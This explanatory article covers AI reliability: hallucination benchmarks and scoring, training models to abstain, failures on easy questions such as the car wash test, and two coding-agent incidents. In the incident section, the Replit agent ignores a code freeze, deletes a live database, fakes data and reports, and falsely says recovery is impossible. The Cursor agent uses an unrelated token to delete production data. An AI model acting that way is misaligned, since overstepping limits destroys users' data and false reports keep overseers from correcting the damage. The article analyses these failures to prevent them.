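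Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, has a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, which is the same as L = 1, and abstaining loses no points.

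When Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and the new version has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

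On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

A model's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, though it is easily mistaken for the share among all questions. Suppose a model answers 57% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 86%. Of the remaining 43% of questions, 86% are wrong answers and the rest are partial answers or abstentions, so the model gives wrong answers to 37% of all questions (0.43 × 0.86).

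Even specialist publications get this wrong. A newsletter item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Under that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash er smart* correctly explains that a 91% rate for Gemini 3 Flash doesn't mean that 91% of its answers are false.

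A similar confusion may explain a figure that circulated in November 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes that rate to Artificial Analysis, but the company's own page lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. Voss probably mixed up the two models. The 4.2% may instead be a share of all questions, since a net score of 54 and a rate of 11% imply that Carbon answered about 4.6% of all questions wrongly. Voss cites an update of 7 November, so Artificial Analysis may also have revised its figures since then. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) likewise calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon leads on the net score, not the hallucination rate.

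A model can get a low hallucination rate simply by declining to answer. One that always declines has a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. In September, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the older questions, 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

The leading models of late 2026 still differ greatly in how much they guess. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 mean that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which model ranks higher depends on the penalty for errors. Fable leads by nine points if there is no penalty, and Carbon leads by eight if each error loses one point. If each error loses three points, Carbon has about 45 points and Fable about 2.

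Artificial Analysis' main index, which combines nine tests, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. If a model gets half the questions right and a fifth wrong and leaves the rest blank, another guess raises its expected score only if the model is more than about 62% sure of the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked for prominent rankings to penalize wrong answers, and this one does, but only on one of its nine tests. It also gives 10% of its weight to a version of Humanity's Last Exam that is still marked right or wrong.

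### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some theorists hold that no scoring reform can solve the problem, because any language model must hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives several proofs. One works like an examiner who reads every pupil's answers before writing the answer key. She makes the key disagree with the first pupil on question one, the second pupil on question two, and so on, so every pupil gets at least one question wrong. Because all possible language models can be put in a numbered list, the same method produces a set of "true" answers on which every model gets at least one wrong.

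Another proof uses the halting problem, the task of telling whether a computer program will stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. If a model got only finitely many cases wrong, someone could correct those cases with a table and have a method that works for all programs. So any model that attempts the task must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

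OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both sides can be right, because they define hallucination differently. In Mohsin and colleagues' proofs, any output that differs from the true answer, including "I don't know", counts as a hallucination, and in the halting proof the model may only answer yes or no. The proofs no longer apply if a hallucination is a plausible falsehood presented as fact. A cautious program could run the code for an hour, report that it stops if it has stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know", without ever being wrong.

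The proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly. They don't show how often a model will fail on the questions people ask, because the correct answers in the proofs are chosen specifically to make every model fail. A more practical worry is that a model may have to leave out true statements to avoid false ones. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a model which generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

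To limit that drawback, a model has to recognise the questions it can't answer. There is some evidence that models can do this better than their replies suggest. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small models from five families on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some were unanswerable because a necessary document was missing, for example. Just before each reply, the study compared how strongly the model favoured its most likely opening for an answer and its most likely opening for an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this measure ranked them correctly about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

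Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components in the earlier layers made an answer more likely, and later ones made it less likely, but often not by enough. A small program trained to read these components made the decision correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did. It also reduced needless abstentions. This suggests that some hallucinations come from poor use of information the model already has, which better training could correct. However, the questions had no available answer, and a model may find it harder to recognise that it has never learned an obscure fact.

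### Would users accept more abstention?

Perhaps developers build models that guess because customers prefer them. TechRadar notes that many users expect quick, smooth replies and that "I'm not sure" can feel awkward in a chatbot, though being misled is probably worse. If customer preference is the main reason, changing the benchmarks would achieve little, since companies would still want models that always answer.

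How willing users are to accept no answer depends on what they are doing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Someone stuck on a crossword may welcome a guess, but a nurse checking a dose would not. Open rubrics suit both cases because they test whether a model can guess in one and abstain in the other. But the researchers admit that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so developers still have to choose a default. OpenAI's published guidelines only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and don't specify by how much.

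GPT-5-mini declines to answer half the questions in SimpleQA. A general assistant that refused that often would be tiresome, but SimpleQA's questions are deliberately obscure, and ordinary requests would trigger fewer refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon is further evidence that a model can be both cautious and generally useful. It has the second-lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' list, and Tom's Hardware reports that it also ranks first on the company's overall ability index. Neither fact shows what users prefer, and commercial pressure may still help explain why capability gets more research than reliability.

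Search tools help models find answers, and OpenAI says that some models now get nearly everything right on simple tests like SimpleQA. But models still need to abstain when the answer can't be found, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. A model marked only for accuracy still gains by guessing in these cases.

### Training models to abstain

If scoring causes guessing, training with different rewards should reduce it. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried this with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams and had four options, plus an added "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and the reward for "I don't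 know" varied between training runs.

The method worked for Qwen. Before training, and without the option to abstain, it answered 67.5% of questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it answered 48% correctly and 10.3% wrongly, and abstained on 41%. Among the questions it answered, the share it got right rose from 67.5% to about 82%.

Training made the model more cautious, and whether that is an improvement depends again on how serious errors are. The untrained Qwen, given only the option to say "I don't know", answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. With a one-point penalty per wrong answer, the trained and untrained versions score almost the same, about 38 points per 100 questions. With a three-point penalty, the trained version scores about 17 points and the untrained one about −17.

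With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 78%. Jha and colleagues describe the model as highly sensitive to the reward, but simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Granite got about 47% of the questions right before training, so answering everything would earn it slightly less than zero. If it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it scores best by never answering. Qwen would earn about 0.35 per question by answering everything, which is more than the 0.3 for abstaining, so it had no such incentive to abstain on every question. Rewarding abstention works only if the model can predict, at least roughly, which of its answers are likely to be right, and the reward has to suit the model.

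Mathematics questions without answer options caused the opposite problem. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and it still never abstained afterwards. The researchers then tried first training it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". With this added step, the model abstained on 39% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

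The models were small, and the researchers tested each on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. But the results support the claim that rewards affect how often models guess, since changing only the reward for abstaining raised Qwen's abstention rate from 0% to 41%.

Large commercial models have changed in the same direction. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, and a year later Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. The questions had changed by then, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Google could have achieved it through new rewards, a check like the one that compares two answers, or some other method, and the benchmark results don't show which.

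## Easy questions answered wrongly

Models sometimes invent facts they lack, such as a stranger's birthday, but they also fail on questions that require only common knowledge. One such question spread on social media in February 2026: someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away, so should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

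### The car wash question

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked each model the question and made it choose between "walk" and "drive". The test comes from Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many models and sells tools for improving the models' answers. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive". When each model answered ten more times, five were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never.

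Repeating the question showed that some right answers had been lucky. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" on the single try and "walk" in all ten repeats. Each time it gave much the same long argument about the energy needed to produce the food that a walker burns, but it reached the opposite conclusion in the repeats. Kimi K2.5 was right on the single try but in only five of the ten repeats. Even ten tries leave some doubt, since a model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right (0.74^10).

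Some of the wrong replies came close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

People also get this question wrong. A survey company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, answered about as reliably as the average human. But each person answered only once, so the survey measures accuracy across a group, not each person's consistency. Most people would probably give the same answer if asked again, while GPT-5 gave both answers to an identical question. Wunderlich also says people beat 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored above 71.5%, so the number should be 46.

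### Errors that faulty tests had hidden

One viral question can't show how often models fail on easy questions. Old benchmarks of simple questions could, but many of their questions are faulty. Developers usually abandon a benchmark once models score 90% to 95% on it, because they assume the remaining errors are mistakes in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

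The researchers took questions from 15 benchmarks, most of them on school mathematics, logic, reading and common sense, and gave each question to several leading models. If any model's answer differed from the official one, a person inspected the question. The researchers corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One problem from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, describes ten cattle stalls, but its question refers to twenty. They removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions they had sampled. The method misses a faulty question if every model gives the official answer, so the cleaned sets may still contain a few.

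On GSM8K, the models averaged about ten errors before the cleaning and about five after, so roughly half of their apparent errors were real. On a test that asks what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15 errors. In one of its questions, someone couldn't find a spoon and stirred their coffee with a pen. This was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

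OpenAI's o1 did best overall. In its strongest setting it made two errors on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions and five on the 195 pronoun questions. Larger models generally made fewer errors than smaller ones in the same family, but almost every model made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

By reading the errors, the researchers also found a pattern that an accuracy score would not have shown. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models usually named the first. Gemini sometimes stated the correct order and then gave the wrong event as its answer. When the researchers generated more questions in this form, all three models failed more than 85% of them, while other models had no trouble.

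Vendrow and colleagues tested the models of January 2025, so their error counts are out of date, but their explanation for the errors still matters. They argue that if developers retire a test when models score 95%, nobody has much reason to work on the last 5%, where reliable and unreliable models differ. They propose keeping simple tests in use until models score 100%.

Faulty questions still distort results and can make models look worse than they are. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the supposed model errors they examined to the benchmarks themselves. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of each set in at least one of four attempts. The researchers note that its average over the four attempts is a better guide to its reliability.

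### What people find easy

People anticipate a colleague's mistakes by assuming that someone who can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this assumption holds for 32 language models released from 2020 to 2023. The models came from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and an open scientific collaboration's BLOOM.

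The researchers asked the models to add numbers, unscramble words, name cities, answer science questions and rearrange information such as timetables, and worded each task in 15 different ways. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people they expected to fail it, and used a study with human participants to set the scale. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 rates about 35, and adding two numbers of 20 or more digits rates about 99.

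On average, the harder a question was for people, the fewer correct answers the models gave. But the models still made mistakes on the easiest questions. The one near exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, after allowing for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

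Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to rewording, so the word "less" in the paper's title is easy to misread. But these models also abstained less, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an early model would have avoided the question. Zhou and colleagues note that early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which encouraged people to trust them, but could fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92". Writing the same sum as "3913 + 92 =" might produce the right answer.

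After the study, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They present these as anecdotes, which can't show how often the failures happen. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, calls the mismatch with human expectations one of the main concerns about the models' reliability in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*.

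Some things, such as a long calculation or an obscure city, make a question hard for both people and models. Other things, which people hardly notice, can make a question hard for a model even when people find it easy.

### Text in pieces

Letter counting is the oldest popular example. For a long time, models asked how many Rs there are in "strawberry" often answered two instead of three. A language model never receives the letters, because a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so that the model receives three numbers. To count the Rs, the model must have learned which letters each number stands for.

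If this explanation is right, the problem should shrink when a model spells the word out first, because each letter then becomes its own token. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and counted correctly. This is good support for the token explanation, but that explanation covers only questions about spelling and the like, so it doesn't account for wrong answers about car washes.

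### The pull of the familiar answer

A model trained to predict text tends to produce common text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues tested this by keeping a task the same and varying how probable the correct answer was as text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher more accurately when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence than when it was an improbable string of words. The two would be about equally hard for a person following the cipher's rule.

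An error that Vendrow and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have a similar cause. In the problem, a school has 67 classrooms of 66 students and needs buses that seat six each. The model correctly divided 4,422 by 6 and got 737, but then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus. In school problems about buses, the division usually leaves a remainder, so rounding up is usually right. The model seems to have carried that step over from the familiar version of the problem. That can't fully explain the error, though, because the researchers found it more often when the answer had few divisors. It occurred 20% of the time with prime numbers, and nobody has explained why.

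### Details that distract

The third explanation has the most experimental support. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote primary-school word problems with new numbers and, in some versions, added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Both changes lowered the accuracy of the models of that time.

Tests of 2026 models show the same effect. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and added figures to each that invite a calculation. The right response is to point out the impossibility and give no plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight scored below 30%. The more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the more often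 the models failed.

Wu and colleagues kept rewriting requests until a strong model got them wrong, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. But the failures aren't due to ignorance. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognised the problem in 44% of cases and complied anyway. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the story and the figures, over 90% of the replies were right.

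Li and colleagues looked most closely at the mechanism. They measured how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" when the car wash was anywhere from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away. The car has to get there whatever the distance, so a model that took this into account would always answer "drive". For comparison, they did the same with a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if it's near and drive if it's far.

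Six of the seven models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and they switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models' preference for walking fell with distance in nearly the same way whether or not the trip required the car. Requiring the car only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The models treated the need for the car as one factor to weigh against the short distance, when it should have decided the answer.

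The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose "drive" throughout because it favoured driving in general. It barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, the same model was right only once in ten tries.

### Does fixing the example fix the class?

One view is that these failures are curiosities that developers repair within months. Another is that each repair fixes the famous example but not similar questions. Settling this requires testing new models on new questions of the same kind, because both views predict that the models will pass the old one.

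The first view has good support. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly ten times out of ten in the month it was released. The question spread that same month, so Anthropic probably didn't train the model on it. In Opper's *I want to wash my car, the car wash is 50m away*, a later poll with one answer per model, five of six models chose "drive". In Wu and colleagues' test, the models that reason best in general also avoided the most traps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer models are more consistent across repeated runs on tasks they can solve. This held on every benchmark in the study except HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

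Li and colleagues' larger tests come closest to settling the question. They first gave 14 models 142 everyday questions, each with an unstated requirement that rules out the obvious choice. The models averaged 84% accuracy, but only 61.5% when the requirement was that some object be at the destination, as with the car. Accuracy was between 82% and 93% for other kinds of requirement, such as that a shop offer the service or that a tool be able to do the job. Distraction also mattered. In 19 of the scenarios, the researchers varied how strongly the question suggested the wrong choice, and accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest version to 84% with the weakest.

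A right answer can still come from a general leaning, as with GPT-OSS-120B, so Li and colleagues built a second test of 100 question pairs. The two versions of a question differ in one fact, which removes the requirement and reverses the right answer. For example, one pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. In another, the reason for going to the car wash becomes buying a gift card, which doesn't require a car. Human raters checked every pair before any model was tested on it. The table shows the share of right answers for five of the ten models, in the versions available in July 2026.

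| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% |

Taking both columns together, only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the raters, and by less than a percentage point. The best models did better than the raters in the first column, but the second shows that they more often chose the more demanding option when there was no need for it. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters had largely agreed.

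The models still did worst on questions of the car wash type. On average, the ten models recognised 73% of the time that an object had to be present, compared with 92% to 100% for the other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of a model that gets the famous question right but often misses others of the same type. It chose "drive" in Opper's poll, but only 47% of its answers to Li and colleagues' similar questions were correct. A single reply is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the model on the question. Still, anyone who had tried only the famous version would have concluded that GPT-5.4 didn't have this problem.

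Neither view is right about every model. Claude Opus 4.6 missed none of the requirements in the paired test, including the ones about objects, which fixing a single example would not easily explain. All its errors were in the other direction. For GPT-5.4 and the weaker models, this class of problem was still unsolved in July 2026.

### Repairs through the prompt

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the instructions they give it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model was never right without instructions, but it was right 85% of the time when told to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. Supplying facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy to only 30%.

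The repair was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same four-step instruction, used alone, worked in all 100 tries on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers placed it inside longer instructions of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right in 6 of 20 tries with one version and in none of 20 with another.

Tests that use only questions with a hidden requirement can also make a fix look better than it is. An instruction to be careful may lead a model to see obstacles that aren't there, which raises its score on such questions and lowers it on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved performance on the question pairs. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first had raised its score on their earlier test by nine percentage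 points, but on the pairs it only made the model see more requirements that weren't there. Wu and colleagues also report large gains from telling models to check whether a request is feasible, but all their requests were impossible, so they couldn't have noticed this side effect.

Model updates can change the results. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests models on fixed sets of rules, such as those for benefit eligibility, found that several results no longer held six weeks later, even with the same questions and instructions. A company that has checked its model on easy questions therefore needs to repeat the check whenever the model or its instructions change.

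## Coding agents that deleted live data

A wrong answer about a car wash does no harm until someone acts on it, but coding agents act on their own output, so a mistake can destroy data before anyone has read that output. Two such incidents are unusually well documented because the users described them publicly almost at once and the companies replied.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, wanted to build an app without writing the code himself. He used Replit, a website where an agent writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. The app was meant to be a front end, the part users see, for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

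On 17 July, his eighth day of work and before the deletion, Lemkin posted that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He also imposed a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing. The account on SaaStr's website mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only a written instruction, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

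On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the live database was gone. "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" he asked the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent said that it had, and that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, because Replit's rollback function didn't work on databases and every earlier version was gone. But Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, as he wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said the function could reverse database changes.

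Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". Until then, each Replit app had used a single database for both development and live customer data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Replit began giving every app separate development and live databases, and by default kept the agent out of the live one. It also made restoring easier, let the agent consult Replit's internal documentation, and announced a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze.

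### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it came across a login credential that didn't match. It looked for an access token (a password for programs), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to tell the hosting company, Railway, to delete the storage volume that held the live data. The deletion, which nobody had asked for, took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could do anything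 else.

The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered all the data. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the command and the source of the token but differs on what Railway offered its customers. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions existed, though he concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Crane also believed that deleting the volume had also deleted the backups, as Railway had warned in its documentation. According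 to Abdelwahab, the command only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster.

### What stood between the agents and the data

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Agent could change the one database that held test and live data | Token gave access to the whole Railway account |
| Confirmation | Written instructions only | None for programs; a prompt and a 48-hour delay for people using the dashboard |
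| Backups | Rollback worked, though the agent said it wouldn't | Looked lost to the customer, but Railway recovered the data |
| Main change afterwards | Separate databases for development and live data | 48-hour delay for programs too |

In both cases, the only thing meant to stop the agent from deleting the data was a written instruction. Crane calls Cursor's instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Narrower permissions would have prevented both deletions whatever the agent did. With a token that could only manage web addresses, the same command would have produced an error message.

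Confirmation prompts are a weaker protection, because an agent can type DELETE when a website asks for it. Crane therefore wants approval through a separate channel, such as a text message to a person. That would be a problem for Railway, whose customers run scripts that rely on commands taking effect without a human present. A delay avoids this problem because the scripts run as before, and it gives the owner two days to notice that something is missing.

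Backups help only if the same mistake can't destroy them and someone knows how to restore them. Replit's current documentation describes scheduled backups of live databases, which users restore by typing the word "restore". The existing data stays in place during a restore, but users need Replit's support staff to get it back afterwards.

### A wrong action, a broken instruction and a false report

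In the Replit incident, the agent failed in three ways that can also happen separately. It took a wrong action by deleting the live data. It also broke an instruction by making changes during the freeze, which even a useful bug fix would have done. Finally, it gave a false report when it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. An agent can give a false report even after following every instruction, for example by stating that tests passed when it never ran them.

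In the PocketOS case, the agent's action was just as clearly wrong, but it is less clear that it broke an instruction. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The deletion certainly went beyond the task, and any sensible employee would have understood the rule to cover it, but a strict reader could say it didn't. Anyone who relies on written rules therefore has to foresee every way of doing damage.

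For the person repairing the damage, the false report matters most, because repair starts with finding out what is lost and what is left. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have started rebuilding a database he could have restored. Each day of rebuilding would have added to the work lost in a later rollback, which discards everything done since the saved version. SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

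The PocketOS case shows the harm a wrong belief about recovery can do, although in that case the belief came from Railway's documentation and dashboard. Crane put a three-month-old copy into service, and his customers spent a Saturday doing emergency work by hand while their data still existed.

News reports called the Replit agent's claim a lie or a cover-up. Masad's simpler explanation was that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If he is right, the claim was a hallucination, like the invented court decisions. Missing documentation is a harder way to explain the fake data from the day before, but that data doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive either. An agent that is supposed to produce a working page may fill it with made-up records because they make the page look finished.

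A false statement from the agent misleads the person doing the repair whether or not there was any intent behind it, so they should check the logs and the list of backups themselves.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Both agents wrote long apologies when their users asked for an explanation. Replit's agent said that it had "panicked". Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this statement as the agent "on the record".

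An agent's account of events can give an investigator good leads to check against the logs, because the agent usually has a transcript of the commands it ran and their output. *Bad Vibes* (Alvim, 2026), a reply to Crane, argues that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can. This goes too far if it means that the agent's account is useless.

The agent's explanation of why it deleted the data may be wrong. The transcript doesn't record the calculations inside the model that made one command more likely than another. When a user asks why it happened, the model writes whatever explanation fits the conversation, and its training text is full of people explaining their mistakes. A person might say "I panicked" after wrecking a database, so the model is likely to write that too, whatever the real cause was.

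The question can also shape the answer. In his, Lemkin had already said that the agent deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and the agent confirmed each point in its reply.

Parts of the Replit agent's confession are inconsistent. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but the project was nine days old, although the contacts may have taken longer to collect. In a passage that 80 Level quotes, the agent said it ran a database command because the database "appeared empty". If the database was already empty, that command can't have deleted the data. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data, but he did not say in his statement which command did it or why.

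A better way to find the cause is to recreate the situation and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. If it deletes the database in 30 of 100 runs when its first query comes back empty, and in none when the query returns records, the empty result is probably part of the cause. The agent's own explanation is useful for choosing what to vary.

### Severity and frequency

Accuracy, like pass^5, doesn't measure how serious a failure is. Expected loss accounts for this by multiplying the chance of a failure by its severity.

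Suppose one agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and each failure costs $1,000,000, while another fails 50 times in 1,000 tasks and each failure costs $1,000. The first agent is more accurate (99.9% versus 95%), but its expected loss is $1,000 per task (0.001 × $1,000,000), which is 20 times the second agent's $50 (0.05 × $1,000).

The first agent's expected loss would fall to $50 if its developer made failures 20 times rarer, at one in 20,000 tasks, or if someone cut the cost of each failure from $1,000,000 to $50,000. Railway's 48-hour delay reduces the cost of a failure. Agents can still issue the wrong command, but the delay can limit the damage to an interruption instead of a lost database.

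Rare failures are also easy to miss in a trial. A company that tries the first agent on 100 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no failures (0.999^100). It would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The second agent has a less than 1% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, so its weakness would show up in the first week. A company that chose between them based on such a trial would probably pick the first agent, which is the more expensive of the two.

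Expected loss can understate the problem. A large firm with thousands of projects can treat an expected loss of $1,000 per task as a running cost, but a small firm may not survive a single million-dollar loss, however good its long-run average would have been.

The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has the real ones. Reports of deleted databases don't include how many tasks agents finished without incident, and measuring how often agents break rules requires controlled tests with repeated runs.

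### Who should have prevented it?

Some blame the models. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that the problem affects "all models and companies that provide agent tools". On this view, the remedy is better training, and tests that measure destructive actions separately from ordinary failures. Better models have not ended such incidents so far. Crane stresses that he was paying for the most capable model on the market. Three months later, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live environment for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. One case can't show whether the newer model does this less often.

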